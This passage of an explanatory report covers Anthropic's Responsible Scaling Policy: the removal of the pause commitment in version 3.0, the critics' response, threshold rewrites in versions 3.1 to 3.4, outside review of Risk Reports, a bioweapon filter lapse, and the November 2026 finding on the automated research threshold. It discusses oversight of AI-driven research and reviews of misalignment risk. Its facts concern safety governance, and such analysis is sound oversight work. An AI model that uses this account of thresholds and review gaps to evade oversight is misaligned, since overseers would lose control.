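| Added | No comparable set of graded public goals | Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Added | Summaries of reports on models that Anthropic deploys | Risk Reports every three to six months, including some internal models |
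| Added | Outside review of procedure only | Review of the substance of some Risk Reports |
| Added | Executives decide, then inform the board and LTBT | Board and LTBT must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Added | No promise to match competitors' safeguards | Significant effort to match better safeguards at similar cost |

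## Did version 3.0 break a promise?

Anthropic did not break its own rules by adopting version 3.0. Every version of the policy had let the board change it, and the company announced the change. But some employees had told outsiders that the policy would hold Anthropic back even when that hurt the company. People who believed them have a reasonable complaint, whether or not the new policy is better.

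### What employees had said

Some of the clearest evidence is an online exchange from 2023 that Mowshowitz reprinted in April 2026. A critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, replied that the critic clearly hadn't read the policy, because the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were "very clear." He quoted the promise to pause and called it "the basic substance of the RSP."

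Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that these commitments would force Anthropic to pause. Oliver Habryka, who had earlier disputed Anthropic's data center security, set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. That fairly describes the narrow point he was answering. But a reader scolded for doubting the commitment was unlikely to conclude that Anthropic might withdraw it before it applied.

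Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy "binds them to a mast," a reference to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he cannot steer toward the Sirens. He said that when he asked staff whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer assurance that it would not push AI capabilities forward, they pointed to the policy as the explicit commitment he should hold them to. Employees also told him at events that they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it.

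Habryka did not name these employees, and outsiders cannot check private conversations. But Hubinger had said similar things publicly, and Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was making commitments it could not later back out of, and said that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

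Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to revise the policy, and he thought it more honest to drop the commitments openly than to break them quietly later. He still considered them broken promises, and wrote, "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He thought the broken promises would make future agreements harder, both between AI companies and with governments.

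Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalled that employees had tried to reassure him in 2022 by saying that Anthropic "commits to not push the frontier." When Anthropic moved to the frontier anyway, Bloom said, the RSP became the new reason to worry less.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. He asked people to notice that he had been "right to call it empty." A commenter searched for an earlier written prediction and found none. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had made such predictions aloud in 2024, in front of Anthropic staff and about 30 other people.

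Three months before version 3.0, Mikhail Samin argued that despite Anthropic's strong internal culture, it was "very unclear what they would do when it matters most." *What could be more topical on the EAF* quotes the passage.

### Karnofsky's defense

Karnofsky published a long defense of version 3.0 on the day Anthropic released it. He had worked with METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and pushed for this change for about a year. Many people seemed to accept the revision reluctantly, but he was "affirmatively excited" about it.

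He argued that the policy had always been open to revision and that he had thought of the original as a first version. He had said much the same before he joined the company, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), where he compared such commitments to a "minimum viable product," an early release that a company improves as it finds problems. He suggested that critics focus less on these documents' lack of rigor and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve open questions.

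LessWrong commenter aysja objected that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the rule that made those safeguards a condition of going ahead. Mowshowitz agreed. Karnofsky answered that his other major projects had changed almost beyond recognition and that he had expected the same of this one. He probably did expect that, but the 2023 policy said to expect mostly "incremental" updates.

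Karnofsky's more substantial argument was that the old requirements had distorted safety work. To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. He thought those limits were a reasonable bet but worried that the company had neglected many small, ordinary security improvements.

Karnofsky expected the distortion to get worse at ASL-4, which people generally understood to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without Anthropic pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements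 and hope the requirement did not apply soon.

But Karnofsky also described a requirement that had worked. He believed the policy had strengthened Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks by giving teams with different managers and priorities a shared goal. This suggests that Yudkowsky's word "empty" is too strong. It also weakens the case for giving up so many binding requirements, since Anthropic could have replaced the unreachable ones with demanding but achievable ones. The Roadmap's goals are nearer, but missing one does not stop a release.

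Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against change. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he wrote, but not hard to change every policy for any reason. But Anthropic decides which reasons are good, and outsiders wanted a commitment partly because they did not want to rely on the company's judgment under commercial pressure.

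### Does the collective-action argument work?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company had not felt that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead."

Kaplan was summarizing what economists call a collective-action problem, in which each party would be better off if all showed restraint but loses out by showing it alone. Anthropic's version has four steps:

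1. The danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would continue with weaker safeguards.
3. Anthropic would fall behind and lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence others.
4. Stopping alone could therefore leave the world in more danger than continuing.

Few people dispute the first step, but one company's restraint can still have an effect. A pause by Anthropic alone makes things worse only if the safety benefits it gives up outweigh the danger its own model would have added plus any reduction in danger from others' reactions to the pause.

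Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, while the safety work Anthropic can do at the frontier removes 1.2 points. If nobody reacts to a pause, Anthropic should continue, because continuing lowers the risk by 0.2 points overall. If a pause would lead governments or competitors to take precautions that remove 0.5 points, Anthropic should pause. Anthropic would have to estimate all of these numbers itself, and it has a large financial interest in the answer.

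The second step assumes that competitors would not react. GovAI thought a pause would be a credible signal of serious danger and could have prompted others to act. Karnofsky doubted this because test results were often unclear. Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it activated its ASL-3 protections, despite a well-resourced randomized trial. Karnofsky thought pausing in such a situation would look like a false alarm.

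This is a good objection to pausing automatically when the evidence is unclear, but a weaker reason to drop the promise when the evidence is clear. Karnofsky thought a unilateral pause as a warning might someday be Anthropic's best option, but he did not want the company to commit to one in advance.

The argument also assumes that Anthropic cannot affect how fast its competitors move. Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race toward more powerful AI leads others to race too. If so, continuing has a downside that the four steps leave out.

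How much Anthropic would lose by stopping depends on how long it stopped and how far ahead it was. Two later decisions suggest that it could afford shorter delays:

- Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported that Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyberdefense could use them.
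- Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights.

Version 3.0 did not require either delay, so Anthropic can hold back without a rule forcing it to. But these delays lasted weeks or months, and Karnofsky was concerned about a pause that might last years. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but six weeks may not count as extended.

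### Why change the policy before the problem arose?

Anthropic acknowledged that when it adopted version 3.0, it had not yet had to choose between stopping alone and falling behind less careful companies. Karnofsky's two-year estimate helps explain why it acted early.

Changing the rule early gave people notice, which Mowshowitz preferred to learning of the change on the day Anthropic broke the old rule. But it also meant Anthropic never had to show that the old exception for careless competitors applied, or acknowledge the overall danger, as that exception required.

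The old exception also assumed that another company would reach the dangerous ability at about the same time as Anthropic or earlier, so Anthropic would add little to the risk. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic was now willing to reach it first. If it did, it might add a lot to the risk. Version 3.0 promises a delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, but only for models that reach the automated R&D threshold.

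### Was the argument available in 2023?

The basic argument was available from the start. In its 2023 introduction to these policies, METR asked what would happen if careful companies slowed down while others rushed ahead. METR suggested letting a company continue if its competitors posed an unacceptable danger and the company had tried every other way to stop them, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

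Anthropic chose the much narrower emergency clause for version 1.0. It had therefore considered the problem of less careful competitors and still made a nearly unconditional promise.

Anthropic had changed its estimate of how the world would respond. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic employee, wrote of the prospects for policy and coordination, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point." Habryka replied that a company cannot find out which firm commitments work best by trying out different ones, because a commitment made as a trial is not firm.

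In explaining the revision, Karnofsky put more weight on design flaws than on the poor outlook for regulation, which he said was not a recent discovery. One flaw was the mistaken belief that tests would reveal a clear line between safe and dangerous models. These flaws better explain why the change came in 2026, because Anthropic learned of them partly by using the policy. They support rewriting the thresholds and tests more directly than they support making so much depend on competitors.

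### Three different complaints

Critics often combine the claims that the new policy is worse, that Anthropic misdescribed the old one, and that people relied on the old one. Each claim needs different evidence, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

Whether the new policy is worse depends on its text and on what Anthropic does under it. Mowshowitz called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He also took up the commentator Peter Wildeford's point that if Anthropic does less than it recommends for the whole industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

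A case of this kind came up in November 2026, when Amodei proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve future ones. InfoCom reported that Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait on its own.

The complaint about misdescription would stand even if version 3.0 were a clear improvement. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, given the company's aims, but he also thought people should hold the company accountable for promising something it could not deliver. Karnofsky's case for the new policy does not address this complaint, although his admission about the impression Anthropic gave partly does. The evidence of misdescription is fairly strong, at least for Hubinger's public statements.

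There is less direct evidence about whether people relied on the promise to pause. Aysja wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in claims like this, but was surprised by how few details he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans as a result. Habryka and Bloom described reassurances from employees, not jobs they had taken. Habryka mainly argued that the policy made working at Anthropic more socially acceptable and kept critics from pressing its employees.

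Amodei later gave some indirect evidence in a November 2026 essay, writing in a passage that Mowshowitz quoted that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was "known for some responsible or positive practice." He did not say which practices, but the RSP was one of the company's best known, so it probably influenced some recruits. It is unknown how many would have gone elsewhere without the promise to pause.

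### GovAI's middle position

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, first reacted negatively to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. They became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options:

- keep the promise and actually pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, at the cost of falling behind
- keep the promise but use the exception for careless competitors, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added
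- drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures such as Risk Reports

They preferred the last option because it is "better to be honest about real-world constraints" than to keep commitments a company will not follow. They agreed that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But this worried them less than it worried others, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

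Their argument is persuasive if those were the only choices. But Williams and Freund also suggested firmer promises that would have been only a small burden on Anthropic, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have made stricter promises about the steps it could take alone while still being honest about what it would not do unless others did too.

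They also worried that if Anthropic called its old commitments unrealistic, other companies might weaken theirs, particularly on pausing, without adding anything like Risk Reports or a Roadmap. Many companies had modeled their frontier safety policies on Anthropic's. Weaker commitments elsewhere would make the collective-action problem worse, since Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend partly on how careful its competitors are.

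Williams and Freund also argued that if no company can safely hold back alone, as Anthropic reasoned, then Anthropic should push harder for rules that apply to all of them. They thought its efforts as of March 2026 fell short, though they recognized that the political climate made such a push difficult.

### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's answer

The dispute returned in October 2026, after someone leaked a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on October 19 that Anthropic's response to the resulting criticism was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, as Constantin reported.

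Calvin listed nine things he thought conflicted with Anthropic's image as a cautious company. They included huge purchases of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. The fifth was version 3.0, in which Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. The sixth was a separate compliance framework, which had no binding rules on models used inside the company and which Calvin considered weaker than the RSP.

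Amodei replied on October 21, calling Calvin's comments constructive and honest but disagreeing with their "thrust." He argued that much of what Calvin criticized followed from Anthropic's long-standing strategy of a "race to the top," in which the company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. He said the strategy worked far better if Anthropic was at the frontier.

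Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine items better, including the draft bill but not version 3.0. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended both the revision and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei also gave nine examples of decisions that had cost Anthropic money but improved safety. He wrote of the decision to delay Mythos, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He said the company's biological safeguards were strict enough to annoy legitimate researchers, and that competitors sometimes used this to win customers. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had been costly, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

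The examples are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue. They are weak evidence about Calvin's fifth item, which was about whether the company would bind itself in advance, because Anthropic chose to delay Mythos and could have chosen otherwise.

Amodei did not think voluntary restraint was enough. In the legislative proposal he published on November 30, he asked Congress for mandatory testing and for a way to block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. According to InfoCom, he argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk. This argument is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0, but also close to what critics had said about Anthropic in February.

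## How did the danger thresholds change in versions 3.1 to 3.4?

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply only to models that reach the automated R&D threshold, so the wording of that threshold determines when the promises take effect. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, less than five months after adopting version 3.0. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The April and May revisions each made a threshold easier to reach in some situations and harder in others, while the July revision only made the automated R&D threshold harder to reach.

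### Three definitions of automated research

Under version 3.0, a model reached the automated R&D threshold if Anthropic determined that it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." Anthropic wrote on its updates page that readers had told it this language needed clarifying. The phrase could mean that AI doubled the overall pace of AI progress, or only that it doubled researchers' productivity.

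Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) based the threshold on the pace of overall progress. It also added a separate way to reach the threshold: models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Version 3.4 kept both routes but added conditions to the one based on the pace of progress.

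| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | No separate test | Enough by itself, if models could replace the whole research staff | Same |
| Pace of progress | Two years of progress in one | Two years of progress in one | Two years of progress in one |
| Compared with | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | That expected pace, and also the fastest extended pace Anthropic has observed without such help |
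| Where the trend leads | No condition | It "could lead to even greater acceleration" | It "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

A pace is "extended" if it lasts at least three model generations. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also required that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects without waiting to observe it.

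Under one reading of version 3.0, a model that doubled researchers' productivity would have crossed the threshold even if overall progress did not double. The April revision ruled out that reading. It also extended the threshold to cover a model that could replace every researcher, even if a shortage of computing power kept overall progress slow.

On its updates page, Anthropic called the changes in this revision minor and wrote that neither of the two main ones significantly changed the substance of the policy. It also played them down in the changelog, but acknowledged there, and not on the updates page, that the new definition "involves some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent."

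### Why doubling 9× gives 81×

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example in a footnote. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain in what Anthropic calls "effective scaleup" is 9-fold. Two such years produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

The footnote adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. In the same example, suppose AI tools let researchers do twice as much, so that algorithms improve 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold, while computing power still triples. The total gain is 27-fold, which is 9 to the power of 1.5, so progress is only one and a half times as fast as before.

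Even this assumes that algorithms improve twice as fast when researchers get twice as much done. The speedup might be smaller, because researchers may have to wait for computers to run their experiments, or may already have found the easiest improvements. A company could therefore report very large gains in productivity and still be well short of the threshold.

### When AI only keeps progress steady

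In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic said that the threshold has not been crossed if AI progress is constant or slowing, even if the company estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without advanced AI tools. Anthropic was answering a question that had come up in discussion.

This could happen if computing power became harder to buy just as AI took over more of the research. Suppose progress used to be 9-fold a year. Without AI it would now be only 3-fold, but AI brings it back to 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, because 9 is 3 squared, but no faster than it used to be.

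The next table shows how the doubling tests apply to this and other invented cases, assuming that the fastest pace over an extended period, before AI contributed much, was 9-fold a year.

| Yearly progress without AI | Actual yearly progress | Doubled under version 3.1? | Doubled under version 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 81× | Yes | Yes |
| 9× | 27× | No | No |
| 3× | 9× | Yes | No |
| 3× | 27× | Yes | No |

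So Anthropic's models could have met the April wording and not the July wording. This is not quite certain if progress was steady, because version 3.1 also required that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration. That condition is easy to satisfy, and AI's growing share of the work would be a good reason to think that progress might soon speed up, though a defender of Anthropic might argue that a steady trend doesn't lead to acceleration.

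The last row is a clearer case. AI triples the pace, and overall progress is already 50% faster than ever before. This would very probably have met the threshold in version 3.1, but it doesn't meet the one in version 3.4, which requires an 81-fold gain. Anthropic's explanation in the changelog concerns constant or slowing progress, but the new wording also excludes some cases of accelerating progress.

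Anthropic only added conditions to the pace test between versions 3.1 and 3.4, so any situation that meets the newer test also meets the older one. The July revision therefore loosened the policy. If Anthropic's models meet the 3.1 test but not the 3.4 test, the company does not yet have to carry out the security projects, record-keeping and other measures attached to the threshold, and its promises to delay do not apply.

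The July revision looks less like a retreat when compared with version 3.0. Version 3.0 measured progress against the years from 2018 to 2024, so if its threshold is read as referring to overall progress, a steady pace would not have met it either. Steady progress could arguably meet the threshold only from April 2 to July 8, when Anthropic compared the actual pace solely with an estimate of what it would have been without AI.

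Anthropic explained that the threshold "is intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement," in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. The company argued that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend might well continue. This is a fair reason to treat steady progress differently. The historical comparison is also easier to check than an estimate of a world without AI tools, although Anthropic still has to make that estimate.

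However, overall progress can hold steady while AI takes over much of the research. Suppose progress from other sources falls to 3-fold a year and stays there, while AI's contribution grows from 3-fold to 9-fold to 27-fold over three years. Total progress is then 9-fold, 27-fold and 81-fold. The pace doubles in the first year under the April test but only in the third under the July test, though Anthropic could act sooner if it sees the doubling coming. Research done largely by AI could also be harder for people to oversee, whatever its pace. The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers part of that danger, but mostly by requiring Anthropic to report on it.

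Small differences in wording mattered because Anthropic's models were close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect, were low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold.

### The threshold for novel weapons

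Version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, replaced the definition of novel chemical and biological weapons production. Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern."

| | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | Version 3.3 onward |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" someone make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier |
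| Who uses it | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Under the new wording, the team must be able to use the model to carry out the whole project, from design to deployment, when it would otherwise need to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number.

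The new wording is harder to meet in one important way, because it requires a model to replace a leading specialist for the whole project. A model that lets a specialist already on the team work several times faster might have counted as significant help under the old wording, but it wouldn't meet the new one. The same is true of a model that solves one of the hardest steps when the team still needs a specialist for the others.

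The new definition is also easier to meet because a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. A model that could replace the specialist on a weapon about as destructive as that pandemic would meet the new definition but not the old one. The comparison with 2023 also helps keep the threshold from shifting over time, since a developer could otherwise argue that a new model adds little to what other recent models already offer.

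### What Anthropic reported about Mythos 5

On June 9, two weeks after version 3.3 took effect, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," but judged that the model had not crossed the novel weapons threshold.

The reported ability closely resembles the first part of the old definition, that a model could significantly help threat actors. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, because the help also had to concern weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. But to conclude that it had not, Anthropic would have had to rely much more on how much damage the weapons could do. Under the new wording, Anthropic could find that the model gives significant help and still conclude that it does not replace a specialist.

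Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed both rewritten thresholds among the policy changes since the February report. According to an account of the report carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic did not claim that its models could replace the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

The order of events is not enough to establish why Anthropic changed the definition. The company had been using Mythos models since February, so it may have had a fair idea in May of what the tests would show. But crossing the threshold would not have prevented the release, because since version 3.0 it had required only wider use of ASL-3 protections and some policy work. Anthropic would also have had to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it met its own, stricter recommendation for the industry.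 That disclosure could have been awkward, but avoiding it is a much weaker motive than avoiding a blocked release would have been.

A threshold's usefulness also depends on whether its safeguards work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a failure that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated answers from Anthropic's models.

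The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that Anthropic had accepted chats with its bioweapons filters off for 11 months. It traced the failure to a setting intended only for Anthropic's staff, which turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 vetted contractors used the affected platforms. Anthropic later searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 as suspicious, but found no clear malicious use. The filters were part of the protections for the lower weapons threshold, which Anthropic had promised to maintain or improve.

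### Who reviews the Risk Reports, and who reads them

Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. The trust can request a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report, even if no model has reached the automated R&D threshold. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed parts of the reports anyway. Its first review, METR (2026), came in May and covered the automated R&D section of the February report.

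When the policy requires a review, it gives reviewers the freedom to publish criticism, but these voluntary reviews did not always come with that freedom. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked on their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. By November, METR had an agreement that let Anthropic redact only non-public information and let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted something.

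Version 3.4 made it easier to divide a review among people with different expertise, as long as at least one of them sees each part of the unredacted report. It also entitled fewer employees to read that report, at least 200 instead of everyone with regular clearance.

Anthropic said that some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share across a growing company. This fits its advice that developers of very advanced AI should restrict what insiders can access. But the policy also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer employees can now do so. Anthropic did not specify how it would choose the 200.

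Version 3.4 also narrowed what a Risk Report must cover. Version 3.0 required each report to include every model publicly available at publication. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic stop at a "coverage date" up to 30 days earlier, to give staff time for more thorough work. Anthropic used the full 30 days for the August report, which covered the period to July 15. Mowshowitz said a month would have seemed fine a year before but now seemed like quite a while.

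Anthropic also changed the comparison it uses for internal models. In version 3.0, a report had to cover an internal model if it posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. In version 3.4, the model's risks must significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report, which can include other internal models. A series of internal models, each only slightly riskier than the last, could therefore become much riskier than any public model without any of them triggering the rule. Reports must still cover models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever the comparison shows. In August, Anthropic did discuss two unreleased models, including one that Mowshowitz thought might be the best in the world.

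Under version 3.4, Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public report and aim to give a brief reason for it. The company said its previous report already met this standard, so the revision turned an existing practice into a requirement. The rule does not cover material that Anthropic leaves out from the start. For the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the report's honesty. According to iXBT, the model's review found the report mostly candid but objected that it omitted the most informative incident entirely. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

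The statement in version 3.1 that Anthropic was free to pause did not make the policy stricter or looser, because nothing in version 3.0 had prevented a pause.

### Outside criticism of the edits

These revisions attracted little published criticism compared with version 3.0. The iXBT article called the new weapons threshold softer and quoted both wordings, but covered the change in only one sentence.

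Mowshowitz found the new research threshold "harder to parse but fine." He was more concerned about the weapons threshold, which he thought now covered only one route to disaster, AI replacing scarce experts. He considered that a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the others.

He also complained more broadly about how AI companies treat such thresholds. He expected companies to redefine or otherwise get around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act as though a plainly dangerous model had crossed it even if it technically hadn't. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had made good decisions so far about what to release, and he did not want rules that could never be relaxed, because companies would then avoid strict ones. But he wanted a much higher bar for changing a rule, "especially in response to a pending event," and wanted companies to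 make some real sacrifices even when a rule had come to look foolish.

Version 3.4 was apparently still the latest in mid-November. On November 12, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August report, although the company had disclosed in a securities filing two days earlier that it had met the automated R&D threshold.

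## What followed when Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold?

Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, that it had met its automated R&D threshold. Meeting the threshold did not require the company to stop training or withdraw a model, and it said only that it was "evaluating the implications." Under Version 2.2 of the policy, a model that reached a similar threshold would have needed security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its weights.

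### How the prospectus changed

A company that sells shares to the public describes its main risks in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the company had revised its account of the AI research threshold twice in 15 days.

| Filing | What Anthropic wrote about the pace of its research |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
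| November 2 | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past missed an acceleration until afterward |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold |

In the last version, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It had made its finding "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress," not on what it had observed from current models. It did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

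In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain," and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. This and Anthropic's statement that it had met the threshold can both be true, because the card concerns a single model. Under the policy, Anthropic also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress from one model to the next.

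Anthropic relied on expectations because much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators." A new model's test scores reflect finished research, so a company that waits for the scores to show a doubling will learn of it late. This is a good reason to use forecasts, but they make the finding hard for outsiders to check.

### What METR measured inside Anthropic

On November 5, between the two amendments, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had worked with the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and spending on AI agents, and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted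 that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reported that three of these had finished training between July and October.

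After combining the scores with its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and it attributed perhaps 80 percent of it to AI, though it called that estimate uncertain. According to CNA, METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. Researchers mostly used it as an assistant.

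Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave much higher estimates, saying in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

METR listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, where performance may have improved faster than on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But further automation could already be adding speed that the scores do not yet show. METR found no clear shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would slow progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed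 its mind about this several times during the study.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a more specific objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After adjusting for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part of its analysis that Anthropic had not redacted.

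Outsiders cannot confirm whether Shlegeris is right. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and former Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." That danger is real, and he acknowledged that Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the details secret. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its finding on five days later.

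### Did the measured speedup meet the threshold?

METR's estimate of 1.9 is nearly a doubling, but it does not match either comparison in version 3.4. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest extended pace Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, whereas METR used the average over an earlier period. If the fastest stretch was faster than that average, the policy's ratio would be below 1.9.

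The policy also compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect today without AI. METR's figures allow a rough estimate of this, assuming that the earlier pace owed little to AI:

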